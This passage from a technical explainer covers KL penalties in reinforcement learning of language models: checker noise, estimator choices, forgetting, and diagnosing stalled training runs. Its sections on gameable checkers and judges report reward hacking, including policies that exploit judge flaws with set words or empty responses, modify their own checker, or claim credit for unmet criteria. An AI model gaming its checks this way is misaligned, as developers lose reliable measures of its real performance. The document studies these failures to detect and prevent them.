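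1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

For a target pass rate of 90%, β has to be 0.46 if the reference model already solves the problem half the time, 0.23 if it solves it 10% of the time, and 0.15 if it solves it 1% of the time. Dymetman recommends choosing a target pass rate and deriving β from it, because the same β affects easy and hard problems so differently.

At β = 0.05, the optimal policy answers correctly at least 90% of the time even if the reference solves the problem only once in 50 million attempts. GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards weakens the penalty further when correct answers are rare. With an accurate check, the penalty therefore seldom keeps the optimal policy close to a mediocre reference at the coefficients developers use. If accuracy stays low, slow training or a lack of correct samples is a likelier cause than the penalty.

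With a verifiable reward, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference also has a ceiling of −ln A nats, where A is the reference's pass rate. This is the divergence of a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference. The ceiling is 4.6 nats for a problem with a 1% pass rate and 13.8 nats for one with a pass rate of one in a million, and lowering β cannot move the optimum past it. With Gaussian scores from a learned reward model, the optimal divergence grows as 1/β² without limit as β falls, because some rarer response always scores higher.

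### Random and repeatable checker errors

Real checkers make mistakes. As before, J is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones. If the errors are random, so that the checker might judge the same response differently next time, a correct response earns J more points on average than a wrong one. The odds of a correct answer then rise by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). Starting from a 1% pass rate, the optimal policy reaches:

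| J | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| −0.2 | 0.8% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

Halving J has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer can compensate for random errors by loosening the constraint, as long as J is positive.

Loosening the KL constraint helps much less when the checker repeats its errors. Suppose a checker accepts half of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so that J is 0.2, and always gives the same verdict on the same response. Every accepted response scores 1, so the optimal policy keeps their relative proportions from the reference policy. However small β is, the odds of a correct answer can rise by at most a factor of 0.5/0.3, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which takes the pass rate from 1% to 1.7%. A checker that never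 accepts a wrong answer has no such limit, even if it rejects many correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is therefore 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the LLM checker. For a problem with an initial pass rate of 1% and β = 0.1, random errors at these rates would limit the pass rate after training to about 99% with the rule-based checker and 60% with the LLM checker. If the LLM checker instead made the same error every time it saw the same answer, its limit would be about 2.5%.

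Measured error rates also depend heavily on software details. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Code tests tend to make the opposite error of accepting wrong programs. An attacker making repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

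### How noise affects the course of training

*Rate or Fate?* follows the probability p of a wrong answer while GRPO trains on a checker with random errors. In the simplest case, with one way of being right and one of being wrong, and no KL penalty,

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p keeps falling toward zero. According to the paper, a noisier checker then mainly slows training and doesn't change where it ends up.

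A KL penalty removes that guarantee. The policy settles where the pull toward the reference balances the push from the reward, and that point depends on J. The policy ends up better than the reference if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and worse if J is negative. Noise that would only delay an unpenalized run can therefore permanently lower the accuracy of a penalized one.

To test the theory without a penalty, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. The model started at 12.8% accuracy and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs for each setting:

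| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy changed direction near J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

The two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results, which the equation may explain. When about 87% of programs are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of the wrong ones produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44. A checker that instead rejects 70% of the correct ones gives almost every program a zero, so the standard deviation is only 0.19. Dividing by σ therefore makes the second checker's initial push about 2.3 times as strong.

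J does not predict every outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The gain largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. The model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but an improvement on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a checker works.

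In other experiments in the survey, random errors caused much larger losses, up to 30.7 points. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, both of which Gupta and Joshi give as reasons noise could lower the final accuracy. The runs also omitted the usual clipping of updates. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the penalty is at most part of the explanation.

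### Why many recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is an influential recipe without a KL term. The team argued that RLHF adjusts a model's behavior while keeping it close to its starting point, but that learning to reason at length requires moving far from it. They also rewrote math problems so that every answer was an integer, which made checking more reliable. Their Qwen2.5-32B model reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO.

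*DAPO* shows that a strong recipe can work without the KL penalty, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much the penalty would have lowered performance. The team added their other changes one at a time, and the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts on which the sampled responses were all correct or all wrong. The responses to such a prompt all receive the same reward, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

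Later models also dropped the KL term, for various reasons. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it freed the model's full potential without harming stability. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites GLM-4.5 as a precedent and reports that less restricted updates led to neither overoptimization nor instability. *GLM-5* (2026) reports dropping the term to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the team's two GPUs could not hold the policy and the reference model in memory together. Because some developers dropped the penalty for convenience, the spread of KL-free training is weaker evidence against it than it looks.

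*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain. The team found that some domains, including mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none. The same training stage also covered general tasks, for which a generative reward model scored each response against criteria specific to its prompt. A single β would have constrained the math as tightly as these tasks, whose reward is less reliable.

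Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with exactly checkable answers and varied β from 0.05 to 1. Smaller values gave higher accuracy. At β = 1, even the optimal policy could raise the odds of a correct answer only 2.7-fold, so some loss of accuracy there was inevitable.

### Estimating the penalty

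Two training programs with the same β may not apply the same constraint, because they can estimate the KL divergence in different ways. Write q for a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The two common estimators are

K1 = −ln q

K3 = q − 1 − ln q

Both estimators average to the correct divergence when the samples come from the current policy, and K3 usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimator's average is correct.

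The gradient depends on where the code puts the KL estimate. Lambert explains that PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a constant that adjusts that response's reward, but in the loss, the code differentiates it. The exact gradient is the sum of both effects, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs.

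Take the earlier example in which the reference gives A 10% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. K1 and K3 both average 0.51 nats. The correct gradient of the KL divergence with respect to A's log-odds is 0.55, which should push the policy back toward the reference. The table compares this with the gradient from each arrangement and with what happened in Shah and colleagues' training runs:

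| Estimator and placement | Gradient in the example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.55 | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | Partial or complete collapse |

K1 in the loss applies no constraint on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference. If the policy gives A 1% of the time and the reference gives it 10%, the penalty should raise A's reward. K1 is −2.3 for A, so subtracting it does raise the reward. K3 is +6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward and makes the policy give A even less often.

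GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, where it acts as a different penalty that pulls each token's distribution toward the reference's. Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward led to higher math scores than K3 in the loss, with relative gains of about 6% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the accuracy gain that developers attribute to dropping the KL term may therefore come from dropping a poor implementation of it.

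*DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies another weakness of K3 in the loss. The gradient weights each sampled token by q, which grows without limit as the policy makes a token rarer than it was under the reference. To fix this, the paper multiplies K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio equals 1 when the two policies are the same, but its gradient supplies the missing effect. In the example, the total becomes the correct 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

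### Stability with outdated samples

A KL penalty can be useful even when the checker makes no mistakes. Large training runs often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy so that generation and training can run at the same time. Shah and colleagues tested KL penalties in this setting with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle with an exact check, at three levels of delay. Without a KL term, training became unstable in some of these runs. With β = 0.005, either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept training stable, and a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B on math gave the same result.

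A constraint can keep the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of the SFT model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also discards below-average responses if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. The penalty toward a recent policy in *Target Policy Optimization* served a similar purpose by letting the code reuse each batch of responses for several updates. These methods address outdated samples directly and still let the policy move a long way over the whole run.

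### Forgetting

Checks on math and code do not measure a model's other skills, so a policy can lose those skills without losing reward. Work cited earlier found that divergence from the original model closely predicts forgetting, but a KL penalty is not necessarily the best remedy. Shah and colleagues trained models only on math, then also tested them on college physics, chemistry and biology. Raising β lowered performance on these subjects too, but using a correct gradient helped. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, beat K3 in the loss by 19% in relative terms for Qwen and 4% for Llama. The three subjects are close to math, however, so these scores are weak evidence about skills such as writing or translation.

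DeepSeek's recipes rely on other methods to preserve a range of skills. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trained reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage because training on them in sequence tends to erase earlier skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead trained separate specialists with GRPO and then combined them by minimizing

Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. More than ten specialists took part, each serving mainly as a guide for its own kind of task. A KL term is here the entire objective, and it carries skills into the model instead of holding the model back, because the policies it points to are already good.

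A faulty checker can also cause forgetting. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.2-3B was trained on math with noisy rewards. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Which correct answers survive

A policy that always writes the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that can solve the problem in ten ways. Dymetman points out that a 0–1 reward therefore leaves the choice between them open. A small KL penalty settles the choice in principle. As β falls toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the always-correct policy closest to the reference, which keeps the reference's relative probabilities for correct answers.

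Without a penalty, the outcome depends on the training algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that GRPO eventually settles on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. If the reference uses one method for 60% of its correct solutions and another for 40%, the KL-penalized optimum keeps that split, but unpenalized GRPO ends up using only the first. Losing the second method matters when users sample many attempts at a hard problem. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised single-attempt accuracy but left the model less likely than the base model to succeed at least once in many attempts.

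In practice, a small β may not preserve the split either. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, and a checker accepted a sequence if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not copy the reference's proportions among the nine valid sequences. At β = 0.2, three of these sequences received 97% of the probability, although the ideal policy would have given about half to the other six. At β = 0.1, a single sequence received 97%.

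The collapse did make the model accurate. When Dymetman fitted the same kind of model to cover all nine valid sequences, only 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than the reference's 35%. A larger language model is better able to be both accurate and varied, but the example shows why a tiny coefficient, such as the 0.0001 that NVIDIA's team used partly to preserve variety, may have little influence on which correct answers the model keeps producing.

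### Checkers that a policy can game

A policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors only if they are repeatable rather than random. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, where the checker wrongly accepted any response with a particular feature. When that feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the word and how much reward the word added.

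LLM judges have similar weaknesses even when no one has planted them. In one case from the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted.

A 0–1 reward does limit how much reward these exploits can earn. A learned reward model may score an exploit far above any honest answer, but a checker can give it at most 1, the same as a correct answer. The KL-penalized optimum therefore keeps exploits and accepted correct answers in the same ratio as the reference. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and produces an exploit 0.1% of the time, exploits make up only 0.5% of accepted responses at any β. If it solves a harder problem 0.1% of the time and produces an exploit 1% of the time, they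 make up 91%. With no KL term, any mix of exploits and accepted correct answers is equally optimal, so which becomes more common depends on the course of training.

On this account, a KL penalty protects a policy on problems that the reference can already solve and helps little on those it can't. Gupta and Joshi's review offers some support for this, since policies that could modify their own checker succeeded most readily when honest rewards were scarce. Repairing the checker helps on both kinds of problem. In the experiments with empty responses, training the judge to reject known exploits prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. However, a fresh search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

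### Tasks without a checker

Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no answer that a program can verify. *DeepSeek-V4* handles them with written criteria and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as this reward model, and it gets better at judging during training. This removes the separate scalar reward model, but the reward again depends on a learned judge and is subject to its errors.

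Better judges solve only part of the problem. In medical experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained with a weak judge learned to get credit for criteria they had not met. The share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not really met rose from 39% to 65% during training. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared the responses without seeing the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had met the criteria, but they left out much of what makes a response good.

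Some methods replace known answers with the majority answer among the policy's own responses. This can help on small sets of problems, but when the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. In one long run, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Known answers for 20% of the problems were enough to prevent a collapse when those problems were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random.

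### Correct answers that never appear

The optimal-policy formula predicts large improvements even from a tiny starting pass rate, but achieving them still depends on sampling a correct answer. With 16 responses per prompt, as in *DAPO*, a problem with a 1% pass rate gets at least one correct response about 15% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.01%, that happens about once in 600 visits to the prompt, and on the other visits every reward is zero.

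*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that GRPO does not directly reinforce a correct response that was not sampled, with or without a KL term. The KL term adds β(π_ref − π) to the update of a response's score, which can raise a correct response's probability back to its reference level, but no higher. Lowering β does not help the policy find a response that the reference almost never gives.

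Developers therefore have to choose problems near the limit of what the policy can solve. *GLM-5* trained on problems that the previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. A stronger model's solutions show that a problem is solvable, but they help the policy only if it starts producing correct answers itself or trains on those solutions. Fine-tuning on them before reinforcement learning gives the policy a better reference, and samples from that reference are more likely to earn a reward.

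## How to tell what is limiting a training run

When a policy stops improving, the cause is usually one of four problems. β may be too high for a good reward model, the reward model may be too weak to justify moving the policy further from the reference model, the policy may already be overoptimizing, or the reference model may almost never produce good responses. Lowering β solves the first problem, makes overoptimization worse and rarely helps much with the other two. The training curve isn't enough to tell these problems apart, but a few hundred fresh labels and some extra sampling usually are.

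### Score several checkpoints independently

A team can save about five checkpoints, including the reference, and generate a response from each to the same 400 prompts. People or a stronger judge then compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference's. These evaluators should have had no part in training the reward model. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

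Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a cheaper substitute that Bai and colleagues used in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized the policy against only one. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that model no longer meant higher scores from the other. But both halves contain the same labelers' mistakes, so this method misses any error that both models learned.

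LLM judges seem to work better when they compare two responses than when they grade each one alone. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 60% of the pairs in one test tied. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, only 4% tied, and its choices captured 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21%. Some deliberately easy pairs inflated these gains. The order of the responses can also matter. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GPT-4.1 nano slightly favored the first response, so they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

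Plotting the win rate and the proxy reward against √KL helps show what is limiting a run, with KL measured from the original SFT model even if the run resets its reference. Under the earlier Gaussian formula, true reward rises linearly with √KL, and rises faster with a better reward model, so a win rate that barely rises from the start suggests a weak reward model or a poor reference. A win rate that rises and then falls suggests overoptimization.

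You can't predict where the peak will be from the early slope. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) forecasts gains in human ratings before any optimization, but even choosing the better of two samples usually went beyond the range where the paper had checked its forecasts. A small KL doesn't prove that a run is safe, because a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little KL, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

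### Compare values of β at equal KL

You can repeat the run once with β halved and once with β doubled, continuing each run until its KL stops growing, and then compare the independent scores at the same KL. Checkpoints from different runs rarely have exactly the same KL, so Ackermann and colleagues interpolated each run's scores onto a common grid of KL values and bootstrapped confidence intervals across seeds.

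If the curves of score against KL coincide, β is too high when the score was still rising where the original run stopped and the run with a lower β reaches a better score. If every run peaks at about the same KL, the reward model is probably setting the limit. If the curves differ, β is also changing the path that training takes, and you can find the best value only by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimizers, so all the runs should use the same algorithm.

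β may be too high without being the main problem. In the 2025 summarization experiments, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 improved the gold score, but no value in the sweep matched retraining the reward model during the run. The retraining used the original comparisons but gave more weight to responses the current policy was likely to produce. In single-seed runs, the full method, which also resets the reference, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. Resetting the reference without retraining the reward model reached 67.5%, so retraining accounts for only part of the gain.

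### Test the reward model on the current policy

One test is to sample two responses to each of 400 prompts from the current policy, have the evaluator choose the better one, and count how often the reward model agrees. The same test is then run on pairs from the reference model. If agreement is good on the reference model's responses but near 50% on the policy's, this suggests that the policy has moved beyond the range where the reward model is reliable.

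Both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, since a correlation pooled over prompts can be misleading. In Landesberg's main test, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses captured only 21% of the possible improvement.

It also helps to sort each prompt's responses by proxy score and check whether quality still rises with the score near the top, because training reinforces the highest-scoring responses most. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a similar audit to decide how many samples best-of-n selection should consider.

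You can estimate reward variance by drawing at least ten responses per prompt, calculating the variance of their scores and averaging over prompts. Comparing reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale first, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* does. Judging β requires the scores in the form training uses. With those scores, the earlier formula predicts a final KL of about Var(r)/(2β²). A run whose KL is far below this value is probably unfinished. If the predicted KL is tiny and agreement is good, the scores vary too little for the chosen β. Except where the faulty reward is flat, a rising gradient norm can give early warning of reward hacking, and it takes little compute to track.

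### Look for good responses in the reference

One test is to sample the reference many times on the prompts where the policy does badly and have the evaluator look for good responses. If none of N samples is good, the reference probably produces good responses less than 3/N of the time (with 95% confidence), which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples. The proxy should not do the search, because in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) the accuracy of proxy-selected answers fell once the number of samples became large.

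Several problems can be separated without any training by sampling responses from the reference policy and comparing the one the evaluator scores highest with the one the reward model scores highest. If neither is good, the reference policy is probably the limit. If only the evaluator's top response is good, the reward model is failing to identify good responses that the reference policy already produces. If both are good but the trained policy's responses are not, the KL penalty or the training itself is the more likely cause.

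Small accuracy gains on hard prompts alone do not show that the reference model is limiting the run. When Ackermann and colleagues trained on MATH with gradient regularization, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 16.2% on the hardest questions and from 31.9% to 41.8% on the next hardest. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups, so by that measure training had a similar effect on each.

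### What each case looks like

| Reading | β too high | Weak reward model | Overoptimization | Good responses too rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent score as √KL grows | Still rising at the end | Nearly flat | Rises, then falls | Nearly flat |
| Proxy reward | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising | Often nearly flat |
| Effect of halving β | Better score | More KL, little gain | Worse score | Little gain |
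| Agreement on reference responses | Good | Near 50% | Good | Can be good |
| Agreement on current responses | Good | Near 50% | Falling toward 50% | Can be good |
| Reward variance per prompt | Low if scores are compressed | High or low | High or low | Often low |
| Evaluator's favorite from the reference | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Proxy's favorite from the same samples | Good | About average | Good from few samples, worse from many | Poor |

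Real runs can have several of these problems at once, as in the example below.

### An invented example

The following run is invented. A team trains a customer-support assistant with β = 0.1, and its human ratings stop improving. The team suspects that the penalty is too strong. It collects 400 new human comparisons against the reference for each checkpoint, and another 400 between pairs of the checkpoint's own responses:

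| KL | √KL | Rise in proxy reward | Human win rate | Reward model's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 nats | 0.7 | 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
| 2 nats | 1.4 | 0.8 | 63% | 55% |
| 4.5 nats | 2.1 | 1.2 | 63% | 51% |
| 8 nats | 2.8 | 1.6 | 61% | 49% |

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each prompt, so the formula predicts a final KL of 0.16/0.02 = 8 nats. The run has settled at that value, so the penalty is limiting how far the policy moves. But a run with β = 0.05 ends at 32 nats with a win rate of 54%, and one with β = 0.2 ends at 2 nats with 63%, the highest win rate in the sweep.

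The labelers also choose the best of 16 reference responses to each of 100 prompts. Their choices beat a fresh reference response 88% of the time, while the reward model's choices from the same samples win 62% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the reference model, so much better responses are available at a small KL divergence, but the reward model often fails to identify them.

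The team should therefore relabel before changing β. Doubling β would avoid 6 nats of needless drift but leave the win rate at about 63%. The new labels should include the current policy's responses, because labels on the starting model's responses can miss the errors that matter. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a judge that favored sycophantic answers, with a 45% error rate. Using 256 labels on the base model's responses reduced the error rate only to about 37%, while using 256 labels chosen by their method, envelope sampling, reduced it to 2.3%.

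After retraining the reward model, the team should rescale its scores to a standard deviation of 0.4, so that β imposes the same constraint as before. It should then restart from the SFT model and repeat the tests with held-out labels. If agreement now stays high at 8 nats and the win rate is still rising there, β is now limiting the run, and lowering it makes sense.

### A stopping rule from robot planning

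*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives a rule for how much optimization is safe and tests it on simulated robots. At each step, a planner draws 256 candidate action sequences around the plan of a policy trained by imitation. It scores them with a reward model learned from preferences and executes the first action of their weighted average. The candidates correspond to samples from the reference model, and the standard weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), so the temperature λ corresponds to β.

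Let s be the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The earlier chi-squared bound then gives

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ·s

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidates. The planner can calculate the proxy gain and s from its own scores and weights, so σ is the only quantity it has to learn from outside.

Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and σ = 0.6. Giving equal weight to the top half of the candidates guarantees a gain of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Using the top quarter guarantees 0.23, but using the top tenth could lose 0.05, and using the single best of 256 could lose about 6.8.

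Bakshi and Bose prove that chi-squared weights, max(0, (score − c)/λ), give the best guarantee, where c makes the weights average 1. As λ falls, each further unit of s adds λ·s to the proxy gain and σ to the possible error. The planner should therefore stop where

λ·s = σ

The proxy gain cannot exceed s times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not optimize. When the true reward is measured on the reward model's scale, this happens if its correlation ρ with the scores across the candidates is zero or negative.

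To estimate σ, an evaluator ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the reward model agrees on a share c of them, then in the Gaussian case

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)) and σ = (standard deviation of the scores) · √(1 − ρ²)

Agreement on 70 pairs again corresponds to ρ = 0.59, so σ is 0.81 times the standard deviation of the scores. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have measured this. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a reward model trained on 500 comparisons had 88% accuracy on held-out pairs but a correlation of only 0.07 on the planner's candidates. Hard optimization against it opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs, while the calibrated rule opened it in all 50 runs.

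The rule did more to prevent losses than to raise returns. On that task, the calibrated planner's return averaged 840, below the imitation policy's 898, and on a task where hard optimization helped, the rule was too cautious. Labeling the planner's own behavior helped more. Replacing half of the 500 comparisons with new ones from the planner's runs raised the return under hard optimization from 504 to 834. A cautious average of several reward models trained on these comparisons reached 975.

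The mathematics also applies to choosing among sampled responses to a prompt, with a person ranking 100 pairs, but Bakshi and Bose did not test language models. The stopping rule is harder to use with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With Gaussian scores, a policy 8 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of about 9 million, which a few thousand samples cannot measure. The formula for ρ would also be approximate, since the gold scores in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues were not quite Gaussian. The threshold is easier to use, because if the reward model agrees with reliable new labels on half or fewer of the current policy's pairs, those labels give no reason to optimize further at any β.

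### Errors that the evaluator shares

All of these tests assume the evaluator's judgments are correct, so a mistake that the evaluator shares with the reward model counts as agreement. Bakshi and Bose prove that independent labeling noise makes their rule more conservative, but shared mistakes can make it not conservative enough. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the author who had labeled the training comparisons also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, but in all 10 with the other author's rankings. Shared bias may not fully explain the difference, because both authors called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for the ties also brought the result to 10 of 10.

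A stronger judge, or a different kind of judge, may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On the errors in which Jev had the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated these errors. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, though noise in the labels could explain part of the gap.

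*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows how win rate can mislead a developer when the same model labels the reward model's training comparisons and judges the trained policies. GPT-4.1 did both. Adding comparisons between a stronger model's responses raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, stayed at 0.30. The paper suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from the extra data that made GPT-4.1 more likely to pick a response.

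A judge's bias can also change as the policy improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models, so a policy that overtakes its judge may appear to have stopped improving. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge on known answers. In a training run, this means including some prompts whose answers a program or an expert can check, and measuring the judge's errors on them at every checkpoint.
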